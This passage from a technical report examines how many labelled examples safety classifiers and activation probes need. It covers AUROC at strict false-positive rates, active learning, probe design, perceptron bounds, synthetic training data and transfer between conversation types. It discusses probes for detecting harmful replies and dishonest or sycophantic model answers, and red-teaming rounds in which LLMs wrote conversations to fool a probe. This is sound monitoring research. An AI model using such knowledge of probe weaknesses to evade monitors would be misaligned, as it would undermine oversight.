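The cases must also be independent. Gao ran the agent ten times on each AgentDojo case but counted the case once, because ten attempts at one task can share the same peculiarity. Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate users experience. If a classifier checks each harmless conversation ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 40% of those conversations will trigger at least one.

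### Why AUROC can look finished too early

AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a classifier could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.999.

More typical classifiers also miss many restricted texts at a strict threshold. If the scores of restricted and permitted texts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 22% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 0.98 to 43%, and 0.99 to 58%. Checkervarty calls a learning curve saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. By that standard, a curve that rises from 0.98 to 0.99 in its last doubling is already saturated, although recall at the strict threshold has risen by a third. Wu and Wei partly avoid this problem by plotting 1 − AUROC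 on a logarithmic scale, where the same step appears as a halving of the error.

Balanced test sets can also contain too few harmless examples to measure low false-alarm rates. Checkervarty tested the harmful-reply probes on 866 conversations, half of them harmless. One false alarm among those 433 harmless conversations would be a rate of 0.23%, so this test set is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%. Even zero false alarms would only put an upper bound of about 0.7% on the rate.

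Gao's experiments show that a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection when false alarms must be rare. On the high-stakes benchmark from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of positives at a threshold set to guarantee at most 5% false alarms. This was partly because there was too little calibration data. With only 69 permitted cases, Gao had to use their highest score as the threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of just 0.7% on the test set. On AgentDojo, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. Gao also changed the training objective to emphasise low false-positive rates, which lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, yet at the 10% setting the classifier caught more positives and raised fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after inspecting the test results, and a similar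 change made detection worse at the 5% setting, so the experiment does not establish a reliable fix.

Other work on safety detectors reports similar reversals. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that letting a model reason before it gives a verdict improves accuracy but can reduce recall at strict thresholds.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report log-space AUROC, which is computed with false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic axis. The range from 0.1% to 1% then gets as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas on an ordinary axis it would get a tenth as much. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure over the same range. This measure is steadier than recall at one fixed false-positive rate, which a few unusual permitted texts can shift a lot. A developer who needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% still needs to check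 recall at that rate.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which examples to label. The developer trains an initial classifier, uses it to pick the unlabelled examples that seem most informative, has someone label them, retrains, and repeats. The usual rule is uncertainty sampling, which *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes as selecting the examples whose classification is least certain. In the earlier example of 10,000 exchanges, random sampling took about 37 labels to find one case in the disagreement region, while a rule that drew half of its examples from that region would take about two.

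*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads applied active learning to unsafe advertisements. Krause and Chang first prompted an LLM to label a large pool of ads. They then grouped similar ads and sent human experts pairs of close neighbours with opposite labels. After each round, they fine-tuned the model on the experts' labels, stopping when it no longer improved.

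The scores here are Cohen's kappa for agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the easier of two tasks, a model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 after training on about 100,000 crowd labels and 0.56 after training on about 400 expert labels. On the harder task, it scored 0.23 with the crowd labels and 0.38 with about 250 expert labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about equally well with either kind of label.

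Better selection can't fully explain this result. The crowd labels were much less accurate, with a kappa against the experts of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were violations, compared with about 40% of the selected ads. Isolating the effect of selection would require a comparison with 400 randomly chosen ads labelled by the same experts. The totals also omit some work, because pairs of experts rated the examples, so 400 training labels took about 800 judgements, and the easier task used about 250 more examples for evaluation.

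Hakimi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same source of labels for selected and random comments. They started with 30 labels and added 50 at a time, up to 530. None of the four selection strategies reliably beat random sampling. Uncertainty sampling did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by very little. With human labels, its average F1 over the learning curve was 0.658, compared with 0.647 for random sampling.

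Their random samples, however, came from a pool that LLMs had already narrowed. One LLM cut about 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, and the researchers then used another LLM's labels to enrich the sample with hostile comments. Active learning can help more in raw traffic, where violations are rare, because it can also find the violations. The two studies are therefore compatible. Much of the reduction in labeling may come from finding enough relevant cases, and less of it from choosing the most informative ones.

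Active learning reduces the number of labels needed for training, but not for evaluation. It deliberately selects unrepresentative examples, so a false-positive rate measured on them is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic. A developer who trains a classifier on 400 selected examples still needs about 3,000 permitted conversations, drawn at random, to support a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate.

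## Linear probes trained on a handful of examples

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, computes 8,192 activations for each token at each layer. A linear probe on one layer therefore has 8,192 weights and a bias, too many for twenty labelled conversations to determine. Infinitely many sets of weights will normally separate the twenty perfectly, but many of them would do badly on new conversations. How well the probe does depends on which set the training method picks and on how far apart the two classes are in the activations.

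### Choosing the weights

The simplest method is to average the activation vectors of the restricted examples, average those of the permitted ones, and use the difference as the weights:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the restricted average and μ₋ the permitted one. A bias of −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the boundary halfway between them. Suppose the only examples in the two-number model are the mustard-gas request at (2, 0.5) and the mustard request at (0.5, 1.5). The weights are then (1.5, −1) and the bias is −0.875, which gives totals of 1.625 for the mustard-gas request and −1.625 for the mustard request. The method has no settings to tune, so it needs no spare examples for that purpose.

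It can, however, give too much weight to activations that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a text's language or length. Whitening corrects for this variation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give the formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each activation varies within a class and which activations vary together. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 on one activation and by 1 on another, but the standard deviations within each class are 4 and 0.5. The difference of means gives weights of (2, 1), which rely mostly on the noisier activation. If the two activations vary independently, whitening divides each weight by that activation's variance, 16 or 0.25, and gives (0.125, 4). If they are also normally distributed within each class, this raises the AUROC from 0.67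 to 0.93.

With few examples, the covariance matrix Σ is much harder to estimate than the averages. For 8,192 activations it has about 34 million distinct entries, and twenty examples don't vary in most directions, so the estimate has no inverse. A developer can blend the estimate with a simpler matrix, or estimate Σ from permitted traffic, which is plentiful.

With logistic regression, the probe training method described earlier, the problem is different because the optimiser keeps increasing the weights once they separate the training examples. Doubling the weights at that point makes every score more confident and lowers the loss. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, usually a multiple of the sum of their squares. This keeps the weights small and favours boundaries that leave a wide gap between the classes. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values instead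 sets many of them to exactly zero.

The best strength for this penalty varies. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got their best results on GPT-4o's activations with a penalty a thousand times stronger than Tyagi and Heimersheim's standard setting. Finding the right strength requires held-out examples, but a developer with three positive examples needs all of them for training, so Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed settings for their main results.

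### Combining the tokens

Different ways of pooling a conversation's token scores can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a probe's scores for four tokens are −2, −2, 6 and −2. Their mean is 0, their maximum is 6 and the last is −2. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, the same length as the first, that determines how much each token counts.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling methods on Llama 3.3 70B. With all of their roughly 8,000 synthetic training examples, attention pooling did best overall, closely followed by mean pooling and by softmax pooling, which gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens. With small training sets, mean pooling did best. Using only the last token consistently did poorly.

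By contrast, Tillman and Mossing found that on GPT-4o, averaging normalised activations over all tokens or taking the maximum of each activation did substantially worse than using the last token. The best pooling method seems to depend on where in a text the model represents the relevant information, which a developer may not know in advance.

More elaborate pooling can help a lot when data is plentiful. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes that combine information from every token and layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On ToxicChat, a dataset of about 10,000 real prompts, simple pooling reached an F1 of 73.5. A version with 100,000 trainable weights reached 80.5, and one with 35 million reached 84.5. But their smallest dataset had 7,000 examples, and they say the minimum needed is unclear.

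### Why a few dozen examples can be enough

Learning theory's general answer to how many examples a linear probe needs is discouraging. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For linear probes with a bias term, this is one more than the number of activations used as input. If the data consist of such a set of points, knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the labels of the others.

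*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives a lower bound of (D − 1)/(32ε) examples, where D is the VC dimension and ε is the acceptable error rate. The bound applies to any method guaranteed to reach that error rate with 99% confidence on every possible dataset. For a linear probe on 8,192 activations and an error rate of 10%, it is 8,192/3.2 = 2,560 examples. Yet Checkervarty's harmful-reply probes had a median half-gain size of 22 examples.

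The two numbers are compatible because the bound covers the worst possible arrangement of the data. A different bound depends on the margin γ, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. This bound comes from the perceptron, an early method for training linear classifiers. The perceptron starts with all weights at zero and takes the examples one at a time. When it misclassifies an example, it adds that example's activations to the weights if the example is restricted and subtracts them if it is permitted.

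Suppose every activation vector has length at most R, and some boundary separates the classes with margin γ. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the restricted side. Each correction increases w·v by at least γ, so after M mistakes w·v is at least Mγ.

The weights can't grow very fast, though. A correction changes their squared length by the example's own squared length, at most R², plus a term that is zero or negative because w had the example on the wrong side. After M mistakes, the length of w is therefore at most R√M. Since w·v can't exceed the length of w:

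Mγ ≤ R√M

M ≤ (R/γ)²

If R/γ is 5, the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes, however many examples it sees. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) proves this bound, which Albert Novikoff published in 1962. The bound does not depend on the number of activations, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. A bias term raises it slightly, to (R² + 1)/γ², which is 26 if R is 5 and γ is 1.

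If the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes over 250 random conversations, it gets at least 90% of them right while learning from them. Those 250 conversations are about a tenth of the 2,560 examples in the general bound. If R/γ were 2, the limit would be four mistakes, and 40 conversations would be enough for the same 90%. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, prove that the finished perceptron's error rate also shrinks in proportion to (R/γ)²/n. They note that no method can guarantee much better than the smaller of d/n and (R/γ)²/n, where d is the number of activations.

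A few dozen examples can therefore be enough when the classes are far apart compared with the overall spread of the activations. This may be true of typical harmful and harmless text but not of one developer's policy, which has to separate requests that may have similar activations, such as the history student's question about mustard gas and the poisoner's request for a recipe. The bound depends on the square of R/γ, so a margin a quarter as wide raises the limit from 25 mistakes to 400.

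Exceptions to a rule have a similar cost. Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend the bound to data that no boundary separates perfectly:

M ≤ (R/γ + √L)²

L is the total amount by which examples fall short of the margin, in units of γ. An example on the wrong side of the boundary by γ contributes 2. Suppose a rule based on general harm has R/γ = 5 but puts three permitted conversations on the restricted side by γ each. L is then 6, and the limit rises from 25 mistakes to 55.

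### Few positives and many negatives

Developers usually have far more permitted conversations than restricted ones. In a paper presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe can make use of the extra permitted examples. Their two tasks were detecting spam among emails from the Enron corporation, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they have said in neutral conditions. Neither task involves a harm policy.

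Some probes were trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and others on the same positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. The spam probes were also tested on text messages, which were not in any probe's training data. The table gives the average change from using the extra negatives, for the five best types of probe. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

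| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The difference of means suggests why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. The random error in w comes from both averages, and its variance is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the sum is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. With 100 of each, the sum is already down to 0.02, so extra negatives still roughly halve the variance but hardly improve the probe.

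The losses on text messages are small, but they matter for a developer whose traffic changes. They may occur because 1,750 negatives from one company, Enron, teach the probe what that company's ordinary email looks like as well as what spam looks like. Negatives from the developer's own traffic would reduce this problem.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to generate more positives. They gave it between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Performance fell when they increased the positives to ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails. The probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

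The paper is inconsistent about how much to copy the positive examples. The main text recommends doubling them, while a figure caption says tripling works best. The text averages over the five best types of probe and the caption over all 13, which may explain the difference, since heavy copying affected the types differently. Probes that compare a text with the class averages got much worse, while those built on sparse autoencoders, described below, kept improving.

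In another experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples to detect spam. The trend was clearest with one to ten positives, but it had exceptions. On text messages, for instance, some probes did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion one.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's data selection makes the results less informative about harm policies. They kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked whether they were spam. This suited their goal of testing whether a probe can read out information the model already has. With a harm policy, the same filter would remove many of the cases where the model's verdict and the policy differ. The experiment is good evidence that a few positive examples can be enough for a probe to find a distinction the model already makes, but it doesn't measure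 how many are needed to teach a probe to follow the policy where it differs from the model's verdicts.

### Starting from synthetic data

A developer can also train a probe on synthetic examples and then adjust it with a few real ones. McKenzie and colleagues did this for high-stakes conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences. They had GPT-4o write roughly 8,000 short texts, such as a plea for help with illegal dumping by a chemical plant and a teacher's question about a flagging compost project. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, social-media posts and attempts to elicit harmful replies.

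Without any examples from those datasets, the attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best LLM classifier. Some of the probe's errors came from individual words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also missed requests that promoted "responsible money laundering".

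McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probes further on 32 to 256 examples, half of them high-stakes, from the four target datasets that had spare examples. Training on 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more the probes outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest LLM classifier in the comparison. Probes trained only on target examples did much worse when few were available, and the synthetic data still helped slightly with 256 target examples.

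The 32 target examples added to the 8,000 synthetic ones the probe had already trained on. They taught it about new kinds of text rather than a new rule, because GPT-4o labelled both sets using the same question about stakes. Moving from general harm to a developer's policy changes the labels, so the early training could slow the probe's learning by teaching it the wrong answers for cases where the two disagree.

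The data also contained few borderline cases. GPT-4o scored each text from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those with scores from 4 to 7. This made the labels cleaner, but a developer can't discard borderline conversations. Even after filtering, two human annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of a sample, and with GPT-4o on 87%.

### Making the activations easier to read

Both experiments tested whether adding other data could make scarce labels more useful. Researchers have also tried changing the probe's input so that it has less to learn.

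One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms. If one feature already matches the rule, a probe might need only a few examples to find it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probing methods on 113 classification tasks, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each task and training-set size, they used validation data to choose the best of several standard methods, then chose again with sparse-autoencoder probes included. Adding these probes did not improve average performance at any size, although they were chosen for up to 40 of the tasks.

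The living-room feature identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. A probe that finds such a feature quickly may still have learned something narrower than the intended rule.

Tillman and Mossing got better results from sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text and beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment and violence. But Kantamneni and colleagues show that such a result depends on the baseline. When they pooled features the same way, the sparse-autoencoder probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes to the baseline.

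Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on GPT-4o's activations just before it answered. This method generally needed the fewest labels, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest with few examples. They suggest that the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at the last token. That would widen the margin in the perceptron bound.

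The method uses up some of the compute that a probe saves, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. A developer willing to run that extra pass could use the model's yes-or-no answer instead. Tillman and Mossing found this a strong alternative that needed no labels, though probes outperformed it with enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes outperformed prompting only after training on target examples. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference from Tillman and Mossing's results to their own more carefully chosen prompts and to a larger gap between their training and test data.

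Tillman and Mossing's labels are also closer to a developer's policy than those in the other experiments. Experts assigned them to 2,610 passages according to OpenAI's own moderation categories. But the question put to the model named only the category, not the rules behind it. One sample passage is a request for a story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another. A model asked whether this contains violence will probably say yes, so if the policy exempts fiction, the probe has to learn the exemption from the labels.

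## Why the number of examples depends on the kinds of conversation covered

The probe experiments so far used different models, concepts and test data, so comparing their example counts can't explain why one concept takes more examples than another. Checkervarty's study allows a fairer comparison because its probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following all have the same design.

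The three concepts have fourteen test sets, each covering a different kind of conversation. High stakes has four, taken from McKenzie and colleagues: chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues, and exchanges with an agent that calls software tools. Harm also has four: an AI making decisions in an institutional role, such as triaging patients; a personal dilemma; a dangerous request that the assistant either refuses or carries out; and an everyday chat request. The instruction concept has six, each built around one way of failing to do what the user asked, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again. Nine of the fourteen sets pair the same user message with a positive and a negative reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would score 0.5 on those sets.

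Four LLMs (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B) wrote the training conversations. Each wrote 600 per concept from a general prompt, which gave a definition and an example, and 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random samples at each size. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 3 27B probes trained on conversations from the detailed prompts, averaged over the four generators.

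| Training examples | High stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the high-stakes probes' scores by at most 0.03 and the harm probes' scores by at most 0.06, whichever LLM wrote the data. The instruction probes' scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.21. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high stakes and harm, and 164 for instruction.

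The figure of 80 examples applies only to Gemma 3 27B. The harm probes on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B were still improving at 590 examples, and the instruction probes on Llama barely learned anything. But the instruction concept needed the most examples on every model where probes could learn it.

The concept and the test set together explain 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale), while the generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explain less than 10%. But within the instruction concept, the choice of generator mattered about as much as the kind of conversation, so a developer with a difficult policy can't assume that any LLM will work as the generator.

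### The coverage test

The instruction concept has six kinds of conversation and the other concepts have four, but that alone can't explain a sevenfold difference in half-gain size. Checkervarty therefore measured how much a probe learns about one kind of conversation from examples of the other kinds.

Personal dilemmas are one of the four kinds of conversation under harm. Checkervarty trained one series of probes on dilemmas alone, another on the mixture of all four kinds, and a third on the mixture without dilemmas. Scoring all three series on dilemmas gives three learning curves for the same test.

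R is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for one kind of conversation alone. Suppose dilemmas make up a quarter of the mixture, and 10 dilemmas alone are enough for half the gain. If the other kinds teach the probe nothing about dilemmas, it needs 40 examples from the mixture, so R is 4. If the other kinds are just as good as dilemmas, it needs 10, so R is 1. The curve for the mixture without dilemmas gives G, the share of the mixture's gain that the other kinds produce on their own.

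A developer can also skip the learning curves and measure the transfer AUROC, T, which is the score of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. The developer can do this on synthetic data before seeing any real traffic.

Checkervarty ran the test on generated conversations and again on real ones from the same sources as the test sets. The table gives medians.

| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
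|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harm | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harm | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

(Each figure is a separate median, so R is not exactly the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.)

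For every concept, a probe needs about 7 to 17 examples of a single kind of conversation to reach half of that kind's gain. The concepts differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. Training only on medical records gives a probe most of what it needs to judge the stakes of a chatbot conversation, but training it to spot replies that contradict their source document helps much less with detecting replies that have drifted back to an earlier question.

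On generated data, the mixture's half-gain size was about ten times as large for instruction as for the other two concepts, but the own-kind size was only 1.6 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds therefore accounts for 79% of the gap on generated data and 66% on real conversations.

R varied widely around these medians. For instruction, it ranged from 1.1 to 266 across kinds and generators. Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals performed close to chance on every other instruction kind, yet a probe trained on the other kinds got 85% of the gain on refusals. The negative replies in the refusal set all follow a template, so a probe can probably learn to recognise them without learning anything about instructions.

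### More kinds or more examples of each

The usual advice for a fixed budget is to collect more kinds of data and fewer examples of each. One source is *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained on a single dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% of the time on others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on as many as 41 datasets raised accuracy on new tasks to about 70%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

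In the coverage test, this advice matters more for some concepts than for others. Leaving out a kind of conversation typically loses about 5% of the gain for the high-stakes concept, but between a third and a half for the instruction concept.

A single probe can cover several kinds of example, even when training on one kind helps little with another, as long as the training set contains all of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one type of true and false statement, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match what the user believes. But a single linear probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did well on every one. Similarly, Checkervarty's instruction probes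 reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on real data with 300 examples of all six kinds together.

Kinds of conversation can differ in form as well as in subject. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed among whole code repositories, presumably because the average included so much harmless text. An attention probe missed 88% of these long attacks. Training it on long prompts cut that to about 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. A different probe, which scores short windows of tokens and takes the highest score, missed only 3% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts. A better way of combining tokens can therefore replace a whole category of training data, so R and T depend on the design of the probe as well as on the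 concept.

### Why angles between probes can mislead

Checkervarty computed a class-mean direction for each kind of conversation and used one kind's direction to classify another kind's generated examples. The AUROC was 0.95 for high stakes, 0.85 for harm and 0.82 for instruction. A shared direction in the model's activations doesn't seem to explain why high stakes transferred best, because the directions for different kinds were close to perpendicular, and equally so under all three concepts.

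The explanation is that an ordinary angle gives every dimension the same weight, while activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Ying and colleagues found that their data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They corrected for this by weighting the similarity between two probes, w₁ and w₂, by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

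similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

The weighted similarity of two probes is the correlation between their scores on the same data. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights are perpendicular, so their unweighted similarity is 0. But their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because the probes give the same weight to the activation that varies most and opposite weights only to the one that barely changes. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while unweighted similarity explained 56%.

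*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the same effect for harmful requests. Two ways of reading activations from the same layer gave harm directions 73° apart, but each direction still had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on activations read the other way.

By contrast, the 55 harm probes that Shah and colleagues trained pointed in nearly the same direction, perhaps because they were trained on the same negative examples. Each of Checkervarty's kinds of conversation has its own negative examples.

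A high transfer AUROC can also occur alongside a large loss of recall at strict thresholds. Llorente-Saguer took a harm direction from the base version of a small Gemma 3 model and applied it to the post-trained version. AUROC was 0.92, which is 0.06 below that of the post-trained model's own direction, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75% to 18%.

### Estimating the number of examples in advance

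Checkervarty turns the transfer AUROC into a rough estimate of R. If T is 1, the kinds are perfect substitutes and R should be 1. If T is 0.5, they teach each other nothing and R should equal K, the number of kinds. A straight line between these two points gives

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For the harm concept, with four kinds and a T of 0.86 on generated data:

R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 = 1.84

The measured median was 2.1. Multiplying 1.84 by the own-kind half-gain size of 7 gives 13 examples for the mixture; the measured number was 18. With the real conversations' T of 0.75, the rule gives 2.5, which matches the measured value. It is less accurate for instruction on generated data, where it gives 3.0, about half the measured value.

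Now suppose a developer's policy covers eight kinds of conversation and T is 0.75:

R = 1 + 2 × 7 × 0.25 = 4.5

If each kind of conversation alone takes 7 to 17 examples to reach half its gain, the mixture takes about 32 to 77. If the learning-curve formula has a steepness of 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many examples, or about 280 to 690.

These ranges need to be wider because the rule is imprecise. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of the 14 kinds of real conversation, and for 8 of the 13 kinds of generated conversation that Checkervarty could measure. Allowing for a twofold error would widen the developer's half-gain estimate from 32–77 to about 16–150.

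All five of the larger errors on generated data were underestimates. The worst was for conversations in which a reply drifts back to an earlier question, where the rule gave 3.1 and the measured value was 32. One likely reason is that examples from the same LLM share a style, which makes the kinds of conversation look more alike than they are. T for instruction was 0.80 on generated conversations but 0.59 on real ones. A developer who has no real traffic should therefore treat the rule's answer as a minimum.

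The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the policy. Suppose each of the eight kinds is split into two nearly identical halves, such as phishing by email and phishing by text message, so that K is now 16. Each half transfers perfectly to its twin and at 0.75 to the other 14, so the average T rises only to about 0.77. The rule then gives R = 8, almost double the earlier estimate, although the policy hasn't changed. The developer should therefore list kinds that it expects to differ in what a probe must learn.

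T is more useful for comparing policies than for planning how many examples each part of one policy needs. It ranked the three concepts correctly, but it did not predict which of the six instruction kinds would need the most examples. A developer will probably have to train on a clause to find out whether it is difficult.

### Why more synthetic data did not raise the level

Probes trained on the test distributions reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts. Probes trained on 590 synthetic examples averaged 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84. The last 420 of those examples added less than 0.01 for high stakes and harm, but the instruction probes were still improving.

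The shortfall comes mainly from how the LLMs wrote the conversations. When Checkervarty trained on a single kind of conversation, the fitted level was 0.99 to 1.00 with real examples and 0.84 to 0.96 with generated ones. If an LLM's version of a kind of conversation lacks something that real ones have, more examples from the same prompt will lack it too.

Extra examples can make a probe worse. With Llama 3.3's general-prompt data, the instruction probes' scores fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes also got worse when too many of their positive examples were synthetic.

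Changing the prompt improved the probes more than adding examples did. The detailed prompt raised the instruction probes by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, but raised the harm probes by at most 0.03. Checkervarty also had Claude Opus 5 read the data for six of the test sets and write five prompts for each. On one set, probes using the best and worst prompts differed by 0.23 AUROC at 590 examples. The half-gain size varied only by a factor of about 1.2 among prompts that kept to the kind of conversation in question. So the number of examples needed depends largely on the kind of conversation, while the prompt largely determines how good the probe can get.

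Red-teaming helped less. Over ten rounds, LLMs wrote conversations designed to fool the probe, and Checkervarty retrained it on the ones that did. When the LLMs had a description of the test conversations, this raised the instruction probes' scores by 0.12, the high-stakes probes' by 0.05 and the harm probes' by less than 0.01. No red-teamed probe did better than the best probe trained on prompted data alone.

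Most of the harm concept's shortfall comes from one test set, the everyday chat requests, where the average AUROC was 0.74 at 590 examples, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 on the other three. Claude Opus 5 rejected about a sixth of the labels it checked in that set, mostly because they were based on the user's request when they should have been based on the assistant's reply. The synthetic examples had been written to the intended rule. Real examples from the same source as the test set, labelled the same way, brought the probe close to a perfect score. Several hundred synthetic examples could not replace a few dozen that matched the test set's labelling. This looks like an accidental case of a policy line that differs from the generator's understanding of it.

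Checkervarty cites *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026), in which Kirch, Dower and colleagues compared ways of generating training data for probes. By this account, the effect of the method varied greatly between behaviours, and was largest for those defined by the intent behind a reply and smaller for those visible on the surface of the text. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that a probe may need much more varied training data to work in a new domain. Many policy rules depend on intent, so a developer should be especially careful about training on examples of them from a single generator.

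Variety within each kind of conversation also matters. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) held the number of examples fixed and changed how an LLM produced them. They either prompted the LLM to write toxic, sycophantic or otherwise faulty text, or steered it by adding a vector to its activations as it wrote. Classifiers fine-tuned on the best steered data beat those fine-tuned on prompted data for three of four concepts, but only 41 of the 136 steering setups beat prompting. Stronger steering made the texts less diverse, and classifiers tended to do best when the data matched the target concept and was both coherent and varied.

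### From three concepts to a developer's policy

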